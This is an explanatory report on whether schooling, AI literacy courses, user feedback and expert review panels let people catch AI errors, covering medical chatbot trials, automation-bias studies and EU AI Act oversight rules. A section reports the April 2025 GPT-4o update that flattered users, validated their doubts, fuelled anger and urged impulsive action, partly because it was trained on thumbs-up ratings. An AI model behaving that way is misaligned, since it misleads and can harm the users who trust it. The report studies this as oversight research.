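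People who use chatbots for their own health also worry about describing symptoms properly. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), a study of 15 users, found that they had to keep judging whether their wording might mislead the chatbot. One of them, a 68-year-old realtor with a graduate education, had learned what to include from being a patient rather than from his degree. He listed his symptoms first, then when they began and how severe they were, because "that's what my doctor usually focuses on".

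### Would more schooling have helped?

Before the experiment, Bean and colleagues asked participants about their education, English fluency, internet habits, medical expertise and experience with language models. They refer readers to supplementary tables for tests of whether these characteristics confounded the results, but the article itself doesn't report results by education.

The averages are compatible with almost any gap between graduates and everyone else. Suppose 40% of participants were graduates. Chatbot users as a whole would score 34% if graduates scored 46% and everyone else 26%, but also if both groups scored 34%. The study is probably large enough to distinguish these cases. With 1,800 answers from chatbot users, the margin of error on the gap would be about five points either way, or a little more because most people answered twice. Bean and colleagues have published their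 data, so other researchers may be able to make the comparison.

A gap in final answers between graduates and other participants wouldn't show that graduates are better overseers, since they might just know more about illness. Researchers would have to compare the gap among chatbot users with the gap in the control group. They could also check whether graduates gave more of the important symptoms in their first message, and whether they were more likely to keep a relevant condition in their final answer after seeing it in the chatbot's reply. If schooling helps people judge unfamiliar claims, graduates should do better on the second check, even among people with no medical knowledge.

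The results count against the idea that basic schooling is enough. Nearly everyone in a representative British sample has spent ten years or more at school, and most of them still chose the wrong next step. But the experiment may understate what people can do when they try, because each participant received only £2.25 and nobody's health depended on the answer. In the model of the two tax preparers, people with so little at stake would have almost no reason to check. Someone with a real headache would care more, though they might also be too frightened or ill to think clearly.

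The study also can't show whose minds the chatbot changed, or in which direction, because participants didn't answer before seeing its suggestions. In a larger trial, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 adults each read one of 48 scenarios and made a first guess, then answered again after using either a search engine or a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Researchers can therefore count how often people abandoned a right answer or adopted one. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

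One of the Chinese trial's rules could distort its results. The researchers excluded people in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six minutes, but people in the search group only if they finished in under three. If this rule removed people who delegated to the chatbot and finished quickly, as some did in the Argentine trial, the remaining users would look more careful than chatbot users generally are.

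### Chatbots that interview the user

All three models in the British study date from 2024, and the best current ones are much more capable. But more medical knowledge wouldn't have helped much with naming conditions, because the models could already name them in 95% of cases when given the facts. Bean and colleagues suggest that chatbots need to learn to ask, as doctors do when interviewing patients, for key information that a patient may not know is important.

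*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this on people with real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app in the US described their symptoms to one of five chatbots, assigned at random and all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. One answered like an ordinary chatbot and let users decide what to mention. The other four asked for more information before listing possible diagnoses. Two of these covered the standard questions that medical students learn, such as when the problem began and what makes it worse, and the other two chose their own questions.

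The researchers checked the lists against diagnoses that participants said they had received from a healthcare provider. They counted a list as right if the diagnosis was among its top five entries. The chatbots that asked standard questions were right 78% of the time, and those that chose their own questions were right 72% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, the four interviewing chatbots were about 28% more accurate than the ordinary one. The ordinary one was therefore right about 47% of the time if the 28% is in percentage points, or about 59% if it is relative.

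This is good evidence that chatbots can make up for what users fail to volunteer by asking them questions, but the size of the benefit is less clear. About 40,000 people enrolled, roughly a third completed a conversation, and only 1,228 reported a diagnosis. If people with vague symptoms were more likely to give up on a long interview, the interviewing chatbots would look better than they are. Some participants already had their diagnosis when they described their symptoms, which probably made their descriptions better than those of someone who had no idea what was wrong.

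The experiment also addresses only the smaller of the two losses in the British study. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses but not the user's conclusions. A user who gets five possible diagnoses still has to decide which to take seriously and what to do next. If people are as bad at this as the British participants were, a better list will often not improve their decisions.

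People seem to like chatbots that ask them questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), another Google paper, covers four studies with 163 people in total. Participants valued a chatbot's questions even when these delayed the answer by several turns, and in a blinded comparison they rated a chatbot that asked for context as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one. These ratings don't show that the chatbot improved people's answers, though, since the people who used GPT-4o in Britain also thought well of it when it hadn't improved theirs.

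If chatbots interview users, education might give less of an advantage. A person who is asked whether the headache came on suddenly doesn't need to know that sudden onset matters. A chatbot could also have asked the illustrator whether anyone ever slept in her home office. But people with more schooling may understand the questions better and answer them more precisely. The main results from SymptomAI compare the chatbots with each other and don't separate users by education, so they don't show whether interviewing reduces the advantage.

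Two smaller trials may show more about what lay users do with the advice. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* began in July 2026 and plans to recruit 220 adults. Half will use ordinary GPT-4o, and half will use a version that asks questions first, then lists the possible conditions, their likelihood, and a recommended next step. The second version is meant to reduce both losses at once, and the trial measures the user's own answers. If that version does better, the final scores alone won't show whether the questions or the clearer layout made the difference.

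The other trial trains the user instead of changing the chatbot. Capital Medical University's *Improving the Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* is planned for the summer of 2026 in Beijing with 525 adults. It will give some participants a framework for describing symptoms under six headings, which takes about three minutes to use. They will then use ChatGPT, Gemini or sources without AI. If the framework improves descriptions but not final answers, that would support the view that choosing is the harder problem.

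Little published research can show whether teaching people to think critically about chatbots helps less educated people more. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, recruited only Australians without a university education. They compared short lessons by asking people how likely they were to put risky health questions to ChatGPT. People who saw an animation rated themselves slightly less likely to do so than people who saw a set of images (2.42 against 2.69 on a five-point scale). Because the sample included no graduates, the trial can't compare them with less educated people, and it measured what people intended to ask rather than whether they could judge the reply. A review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, found the same weakness in research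 on symptom assessment, which relies largely on what people say they would do rather than what they do.

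## Knowledge about AI and lessons in checking it

Courses in AI literacy rest on the idea that people who understand AI better will rely on it more sensibly. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this on about 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew a little about AI followed its advice more often than people who knew almost nothing, and reliance fell again only among the few who knew a lot.

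### Friendly or enemy aircraft

The participants lived in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the UK. They looked at pictures of military aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten harder rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and couldn't see all of the aircraft's features. In most of the harder rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

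Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1. The score combined how much people had heard about AI, whether they had written code or used AI applications, and how they did on two hard quiz questions (only 25 people got both fully right). The table shows how often people changed their answer after AI advice, adjusted for age, schooling, country and other differences.

| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
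|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience of using it | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge (the quiz) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The fall in reliance at high scores is less certain than the rise before it. In the equation behind the last row, reliance peaks at a score of about 0.42, but three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31. In the unadjusted averages, the peak comes earlier, near the average score of 0.23. The 16% also seems to be the equation's prediction for a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. At the highest score, 0.86, the equation gives about 19%, so the people who knew most about AI probably relied on it about as much as those who knew least.

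People with more schooling changed their answers slightly more often after getting advice. Each step up a six-level education scale was associated with 0.7 percentage points more switching when the advice came from the AI and 0.5 points more when it came from a human analyst. Much of this tendency therefore had little to do with AI.

The switching rate counts both switches that correct a mistake and switches that make one, so this result doesn't show that educated people had worse judgement. The advice was right about half the time, and in the practice rounds people got an average of 2.65 out of five right (53%), barely better than guessing. Someone with that accuracy who switches at random when the advice disagrees with her will turn right answers into wrong ones almost exactly as often as the reverse. The most educated participants switched about 3.5 percentage points more often than the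 least educated. If those extra switches were random, they lowered accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points.

Horowitz and Kahn also found that, among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. People who know more about AI may be better at telling good advice from bad, or their first answers may have been worse. If someone's first answers are wrong 70% of the time and they switch at random, 70% of their switches will correct a mistake. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to compare people whose first answers were equally accurate.

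### Confidence and what people are confident in

Knowing about AI may also make people overconfident in the work they do with it. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026) gave people logic problems from the American law school admission test and promised them extra money for judging their own performance accurately. The study's two experiments had 246 and 452 participants, according to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment. In the first, people with an AI scored about 3 points above the usual level for the test but overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

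On most tests, the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most. With AI help, this difference largely disappeared, and strong and weak performers alike overestimated their scores. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news article from the researchers' own Aalto University, reports that most people rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question. Many pasted in the problem and accepted the answer. A person who does this learns very little about whether the answer is right, however good she is at logic.

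The Aalto article adds that people who considered themselves more AI literate overestimated their scores more, but it doesn't say by how much. Someone who rates her own knowledge of AI generously will probably rate her test score generously too, which could explain the link. Testing what people actually know about AI would give better evidence of whether that knowledge causes overconfidence.

Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Understanding*, found a similar pattern among 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15. Each pupil used ChatGPT for six science problems, each with a suggested opening prompt that was either precise or too vague to produce a useful explanation. Pupils with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the precise prompts from the vague ones (a correlation of −0.49). Pupils who felt more confident about the topic were worse at judging ChatGPT's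 answers, though the researchers did not test whether these pupils knew more about it.

The pupils rated every answer from 1 to 3, where a 2 meant that the answer was general or incomplete. They gave a 2 or 3 to 71.4% of the answers that the researchers considered poor. These answers were vague or superficial but not necessarily false, so a pupil who gave a vague answer a 2 had arguably judged it correctly. The similar figure for good answers, 75.9%, is more worrying, because it means that this way of dividing the ratings hardly distinguished good answers from poor ones. Separate counts of 2s and 3s would show whether pupils saved the top rating for the better answers.

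Even when pupils noticed a problem, they often did nothing about it. They used 76% of the prompts they had just called inefficient. Only 14 pupils asked ChatGPT any follow-up questions, and when pupils correctly rated an answer as unsatisfactory, they followed up just 32% of the time. On average, they explained about half of the science problems correctly, although ChatGPT could have helped them solve all six.

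Whether confidence discourages checking seems to depend on what people are confident in. Koch describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own abilities reported more. In a separate experiment with 249 people, those who overestimated their own competence ignored AI advice they should have taken. Overconfidence in an answer produced with AI can lead people to miss its errors, and they may also reject good advice if they trust their own unaided answer too much.

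People's habits with AI may be a better guide to how well they check its output than how much they think they know about it. Lau and colleagues argue that ordinary critical thinking tests are poorly suited to chatbots, and developed a 13-item questionnaire about verifying AI output, wanting to understand how the models work, and reflecting on the consequences of relying on them. They surveyed 1,365 people across six studies. In the last study, people with higher scores used more kinds of checks, checked more often, and judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with ChatGPT. The paper's abstract gives the direction of these links but not their size. The questionnaire is also self-reported, and careful people may score well and check well for reasons that a course couldn't teach.

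### Teaching people where a model fails

General warnings may not change what people accept, as the physicians with 20 hours of AI training showed. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues tested more specific lessons. They built a system that grouped a model's errors, described what each group had in common, and taught people to be wary of the model on such questions. The lessons made people more accurate when an image-recognition model helped them, but not when a language model helped them with multiple-choice questions.

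Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for the reason. One possibility was that a language model's errors follow no pattern simple enough to teach. To check this, they calculated two numbers for each kind of question:

coverage = the model's errors on this kind of question / all its errors

error ratio = its wrong answers on this kind of question / its right answers on it.

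Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. If 60 of the questions are about statistics and it gets 30 of those wrong, statistics has a coverage of 15% (30 of the 200 errors) and an error ratio of 1 (30 wrong answers to 30 right ones). A warning about statistics would then be worth learning. A warning about "hard questions" might have a higher coverage, but it would also make people distrust many right answers.

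The researchers treated a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model is wrong at least one time in three. On a set of school mathematics problems, five kinds of problem met this threshold for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and they accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For GPT-4o, a better model, only one kind met it, accounting for 11.2% of the errors. Someone who learned that pattern perfectly would still have no warning of the other 89% of errors. Other ways of grouping the problems might reveal more patterns, but lessons of this kind will probably get harder to write as models improve.

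The software may also have described the patterns badly. Stringham and colleagues had an AI judge rate, on a five-point scale, how well descriptions of error patterns matched the known patterns. Mozannar's method never averaged above 3.25, and descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important. Showing a language model all the errors and asking what they had in common worked better, with scores often close to 4.

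The last possibility was that the lessons had worked but the researchers had measured the wrong thing. Mozannar and colleagues had measured how many questions people answered correctly with the AI's help. A lesson might improve someone's oversight by teaching her that the model is bad at moral philosophy. But if she can't answer a philosophy question herself, she may still guess wrong or use the AI's answer because she has nothing better, so her score may not improve.

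Stringham and colleagues therefore asked people to predict when the model would fail. Twenty participants looked at 20 multiple-choice questions and said whether they would use the AI for each. They then learned about the model's strengths and weaknesses from the descriptions used in the earlier study, and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 participants improved, and the average gain was large (0.88 SD). People without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for those with it.

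The gain probably overstates the effect of the lessons. The study had no control group, and people may do better the second time they see a question even without a lesson. Accuracy also rose from 0 to 63% on questions that matched none of the patterns taught, which the lessons don't obviously explain. The participants were doctoral students and their friends, because many people recruited online for a pilot had misunderstood the task or not taken it seriously.

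The lessons also made some judgements worse. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. People seem to have applied warnings to questions that only looked like the ones the warnings described. The illustrator could have the same trouble with a warning about exceptions, since she would first have to recognise that the chatbot's sentence about guests is an exception.

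### A two-hour workshop

Some of the researchers who studied the French pupils also tried teaching. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), they gave pupils aged about 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. The pupils practised predicting whether a prompt would work, evaluating the answer, and revising the prompt or asking for more. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 pupils from the same school who hadn't attended worked on science problems much like those in the earlier study. Half of the suggested prompts left out important information.

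| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a vague prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a precise prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up after accepting a vague prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Pupils who had attended the workshop were twice as likely to ask a follow-up question after a poor start, which was the clearest change. They also distinguished more sharply between answers to precise prompts and answers to vague ones when judging whether ChatGPT was right.

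It is less clear whether they became better at spotting bad prompts or just more suspicious of prompts in general. They rejected more of the vague prompts but also slightly more of the precise ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for precise and vague prompts was 23 percentage points with the workshop and 12.5 without it, but this difference could be due to chance. Suspicion can lower performance if people don't know how to act on it. When pupils without the workshop replaced a precise prompt with their own, they scored about 4 points lower than on the problems where they had accepted one. Pupils who had attended the workshop did not score lower when they replaced precise prompts.

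The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable and had no measure of the pupils' ability in science, so the workshop group may have been stronger from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop also didn't cover checking facts against outside sources, and the study tested whether pupils noticed missing information more than whether they caught false claims.

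Evidence on false claims is less encouraging. Clerc and colleagues cite Puppart and Aru's 2025 study, whose title gives its result: *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. The two results are compatible. A short course may teach people to ask for more when an answer is obviously incomplete, which they can do without knowing the subject. But it can't give them the knowledge to see that a complete and fluent answer is wrong.

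Clerc and colleagues also found that questionnaires predicted behaviour poorly. Pupils' final scores were almost uncorrelated with their views of AI (0.01) and with their ratings of their own thinking skills (0.04). Course organisers who ask participants how much more confident they feel may therefore learn little about whether the course worked.

### A month with a chatbot that was right

People might instead learn to check by using AI. One study found that Anthropic's long-standing users had more successful conversations than newer ones, but it didn't define success as catching errors. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 British and American adults for a month to see whether an AI that explained its reasoning would teach them to recognise fake news. The AI didn't teach them to do so,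 and in some tests they got worse.

The participants attended three sessions, two weeks apart. In each one, they judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o with web search, and judged them again. At the end of each session, they judged new items alone. The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

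This fall is between tests that people took just after using the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a fall from before the study started. Accuracy at the start of each session, when people hadn't used the study's chatbot for two weeks, fell by 6.8 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. A lasting loss of skill should have shown up clearly here. The larger fall may reflect an immediate effect of using a chatbot, such as tiredness or a habit of leaving the work to it.

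Boredom could also explain the fall, because the study had no group that did the same tasks without AI. Each test had only about four new items, so a fall of 15 points means the average participant got roughly 0.6 fewer items right. The decline came almost entirely from participants mistaking fake items for real ones. Their accuracy on real items stayed about the same, though it should have risen if they had simply become more likely to call everything real. This is some evidence that they had become worse at telling the two apart, at least for a while.

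Experiments with a proper comparison group support the same conclusion. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports three randomized experiments on arithmetic and reading with 1,222 people in total. People who had used an AI and then lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had one. Koch describes a field experiment in which students who had practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot later scored 17% lower without it than students who had practised without AI. A version that made students explain their reasoning before it revealed the answer did much less harm.

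These studies measured people's unaided work and did not test whether they noticed an AI's mistakes. But experienced doctors seem to catch an AI's errors mainly because they can reach the right answer themselves, so anything that weakens unaided skill could also weaken oversight.

The way the chatbot talks may matter. In the news study, people whose chatbot had asked guiding questions were better at spotting fakes on their own afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), though they were slightly less accurate during the conversation. This is only a hint, because the researchers examined 21 conversational strategies and didn't assign any of them at random.

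The participants also had no opportunity to learn when the chatbot was wrong, because the researchers had tested it on 55 news items before the study and removed the six it misjudged. People changed their minds in 81% of the conversations where they had started wrong, and in only about 1% of those where they had started right. This was excellent use of AI in this setting, but it also gave participants practice in believing a chatbot that had judged every remaining item correctly in testing.

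### Does checking teach trust?

Even people who check every answer may learn to trust a chatbot too much. In the essay *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less*, Michael Rowe argues that teachers who give the usual advice to verify everything hope, without saying so, that students will find mistakes and learn that AI is unreliable. This works only if students catch the mistakes. As models improve, errors become rarer, and those that remain are fluent, plausible and concentrated where checking is hardest. A student who checks and finds nothing wrong will trust the AI a little more, whether the answer was right or she missed the error.

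Suppose each student in a class checks 20 AI answers in a term (the numbers are invented). If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and students catch half of its errors, 88% of students will find at least one. If a better AI is wrong 2% of the time and students catch only a fifth of its errors, because the remaining errors are less obvious, 8% will find one. With the better AI, more than a quarter of students will accept at least one wrong answer after checking it.

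Most of the trust the students gain is justified, since the better AI is right 98% of the time. But they will see errors in only 0.4% of its answers, a fifth of the true 2%, whereas they saw half of the older AI's errors. The same lesson therefore misleads students more about the AI's reliability as the AI improves.

Rowe's other argument is that checking takes effort, and a student who almost never finds an error gets no reward for it, so the habit fades. He compares this to trusting a satnav, where a driver who follows a bad route soon finds out and usually loses only a few minutes, whereas users never find out that many AI answers were wrong. In the model of the two tax preparers, Dana stopped checking once the AI became accurate enough, for much the same reason.

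Rowe relies on reasoning and his own experience, and the news study only partly supports his argument. Participants expressed agreement with the chatbot in their messages more often in the last session than in the first (28.5% against 20.9%). But they questioned it about as often, or slightly more often (15.6% against 12.8%), so their scrutiny hadn't visibly declined after a month with a chatbot that was almost always right.

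He still wants schools to teach verification. He wants students to learn which claims they can check themselves and which they can only accept or reject based on the source, and to practise on claims where checking gives a clear result. The illustrator can easily check the tax agency's rule about guests, but not a chatbot's prediction that her clients will pay more next year.

A teacher can also provide the missing feedback by planting errors. If five of the 20 answers a student checks contain mistakes and the teacher reveals them afterwards, the student learns from the ones she missed as well as the ones she caught. Abdelghani and colleagues similarly propose that lessons expose pupils to AI failures they can detect. Seeing errors can change how people feel about an AI. The radiographers who worked with an AI that was often wrong trusted it less by the end of a single short study.

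Lower trust doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, though. Students who have just seen an AI fail a quarter of the time may reject good answers from one that fails 2% of the time. The planted errors might also be easier to spot than real ones, which would leave students overconfident in their own checking. A habit learned in class could fade for the reason Rowe gives, once students go back to an AI whose errors they rarely see.

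No published trial seems to settle whether practising on planted errors builds a lasting habit of checking AI answers. The physicians in Pakistan saw planted errors only in the test after their training. Pupils in the French workshop practised on flawed answers, but they were tested after only two days and mostly on vagueness. In a better trial, researchers would teach some classes with planted errors and others with the usual advice to verify everything. A few months later, they would slip a few errors into otherwise correct answers without warning anyone, and count both the wrong answers students accepted and the right ones they rejected. If the habit had faded, they could test whether an occasional planted error in students' everyday use of AI would maintain it.

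## Ordinary users as a safeguard for AI systems

Distributed oversight relies on many people, each checking their own use of an AI system, to find and report its mistakes. Nobody has shown that lessons turn ordinary users into reliable checkers, but the hope is that a company with a great many users could hear about nearly all errors even if each user misses most of them.

Companies collect users' ratings of an AI system's answers, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and can use them to train later versions. Users can also report an error, which the company may then fix for everyone. Users who decide not to act on an answer protect themselves, but the company usually doesn't find out, so the next person may get the same answer.

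User reports can help correct an AI system's errors even if few users know the subject. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells 10,000 people that occasional guests don't affect the home-office tax deduction (the numbers are invented). If 5% of them know the rule, and one in 50 of those reports the error, the company gets ten reports. It could then correct the answer for everybody, including people who know no tax law. But reports from other users help only with errors that many people see. If the chatbot misjudges one person's circumstances, nobody else can report it.

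Ratings are easier to collect but can favor the wrong answer. Suppose 10% of the people who rate the guest-room answer know the rule and give a thumbs-up only to the true answer, which is that the deduction isn't allowed. The rest would like the deduction, so they give a thumbs-up to 70% of answers that allow it and 50% of answers that don't. The false answer gets a thumbs-up 63% of the time and the true one 55%, so training on these ratings would make the false answer more common. The true answer gets more thumbs-ups only if more than one in six raters know the rule.

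### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users' ratings helped cause the problem, though their feedback may also have helped reveal it.

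OpenAI refines its models by scoring their responses with several "reward signals" and adjusting the models to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

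Users' reactions also influenced the decision to release the update. The small number of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. OpenAI's other tests generally looked good too, but none tracked sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the reason. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

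OpenAI began the rollout on a Thursday and finished it the next day. Staff then watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear to them that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. OpenAI doesn't say how much it learned from users' complaints and how much from its own monitoring.

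It is also unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The update combined several changes, including some to the chatbot's memory, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The episode also doesn't show that experts are simply better judges than users. The testers spent a long time with the model and considered its overall behavior, while users who gave a thumbs-up were only indicating that they liked one answer. Users might have noticed the flattery too if OpenAI had asked them about it.

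In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it would do less about false answers, since users who never discover the mistake can stay satisfied for years.

OpenAI also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings are good, and planned to let some users volunteer to test models earlier. Volunteers may give more thoughtful feedback than people who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but they are probably also more interested in AI than most users.

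### Twelve experts and 26 planted errors

Knowing how often one reviewer catches an error helps us work out what a group can catch. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured this for an AI that rates teaching videos. Their 12 reviewers came from universities in Taiwan, and all had a degree and teaching experience.

The reviewers first scored 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science without seeing the AI's scores. They judged ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Then they saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each on a five-point scale, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these deliberate errors were suitable for analysis. In the instructions, the researchers warned reviewers that the AI could be wrong but did not tell them that any scores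 had been changed.

Reviewers caught 44% of the planted errors, where catching an error means rating their agreement with the score at 1 or 2. They also objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors.

Reviewers might catch fewer errors in ordinary work than in the study by Dong and colleagues, which kept only errors that people could verify from the video, without outside knowledge. Spotting a false tax rule in a chatbot's answer usually requires such knowledge.

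However, the planted errors misled few reviewers. Where the AI's score was a planted error, reviewers revised 21% of their own scores, and only 17% of those revisions moved towards the error, which comes to about 11 of 312 scores. Writing down their own scores first may have protected them. Dong and colleagues observe that experts often recognised a bad AI score without changing their own, but someone who thinks the AI is wrong usually has no reason to change a score they believe is right.

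### Adding more reviewers

Suppose several reviewers check each output, they all perform as well as the teachers did, and their mistakes are independent. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the results depend heavily on how many reviewers must object to flag an output.

| Who has to object | Errors caught | Right outputs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 44% | 10% | 19% |
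| At least two of three | 41% | 3% | 44% |
| Any one of three | 82% | 27% | 14% |
| At least six of 25 | 99% | 3% | 61% |

Each reviewer misses 56% of errors, so all three miss 0.56³, or 18%, and at least one objects to the other 82%. Each also accepts 90% of correct outputs, so all three accept 0.9³, or 73%, and at least one objects to the other 27%. Among 1,000 outputs, 50 would be wrong and 950 right. Flagging every output that drew an objection would catch about 41 errors but also flag about 257 correct outputs. Someone would then have to check nearly 300 flagged outputs, of which only about one in seven would be wrong.

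A majority vote produces far fewer false alarms, but it catches only 3 × 0.44² × 0.56 + 0.44³, or 41%, of the errors, slightly less than the 44% one reviewer catches alone. Because each reviewer misses more than half of the errors, the majority usually misses them too, and larger groups miss more. A majority vote among 25 reviewers would catch only 27%.

In the last row of the table, an average of 11 of the 25 reviewers object to a wrong output and two or three object to a right one, so a threshold of six objections separates the two well. A company that knew these rates could get nearly perfect oversight from people who are individually poor at it. But 25 people seldom check the same chatbot answer, and even when they do, their mistakes may not be independent.

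### When everyone misses the same error

One of the biology videos wrongly placed DNA copying in an early stage of meiosis, the division that produces eggs and sperm. Cells copy their DNA before the division begins. The AI caught this error, but all 12 reviewers accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first scored the video. One commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

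If each reviewer had independently had a 44% chance of noticing the error, all 12 would have missed it only about one time in a thousand. The comparison is loose, because the error was in a video rather than in an AI's score, and the researchers chose it as a striking example. But it shows that a group can be much weaker than it would be if its members' chances of noticing were independent, since these reviewers all had degrees and still lacked the same piece of knowledge.

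Suppose that errors come in two equally common kinds, and that every reviewer catches 88% of one kind and none of the other. Each reviewer still catches 44% of errors on average. But flagging every output that any of three reviewers objects to now catches 50% of errors instead of 82%, and if there are as many false alarms as before, only one flag in 11 is correct. Adding reviewers barely helps, because they all miss the second kind of error.

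Replacing one of the three with someone who catches 88% of the second kind of error and none of the first raises the group's catch rate to 93%, even though this person is no better than the others on average. Three people with doctorates in history might all miss the tax agency's exclusive-use rule, and replacing one of them with the bookkeeper who left school at 18 would help more than adding a fourth historian. But a majority vote would waste her knowledge, because the two historians would outvote her on every error that only she could see.

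People with similar schooling may well have similar blind spots, but the video study can't show how similar, because it had no reviewers with less schooling for comparison.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires organisations to prepare the people who use and oversee AI at work. But lawmakers weakened one of these requirements in 2026 and postponed others.

From February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act required organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff (Data Protection Report, *AI literacy*, 2025). In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with encouragement (Digital Watch, *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*). The European Parliament wanted to keep a duty on companies and passed its amendments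 by 569 votes to 45 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*).

The compromise, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026 and requires organisations to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff. They must consider people's knowledge, experience, education and training, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers thought a stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened small ones most. The regulation removed the stricter duty a week before national authorities were due to start enforcing Article 4 on 3 August 2026 (Inside Privacy, *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*).

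The demands on overseers are more specific, but they apply only to high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page with the law's current text, says providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, though awareness may not help much, since even the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan showed this bias.

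When an AI system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, Article 14 also requires two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If the two people did as well as the teachers and made independent mistakes, both would accept 31% of wrong matches, compared with 56% for one person, and at least one would reject 19% of correct matches, compared with 10% for one person. If they tended to make the same mistakes, the second person would add much less protection.

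The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. These organisations must also report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities, whereas chatbot users report problems voluntarily, for the benefit of others. Neither article requires a degree or specifies how much training is enough.

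The 2026 regulation delayed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027.

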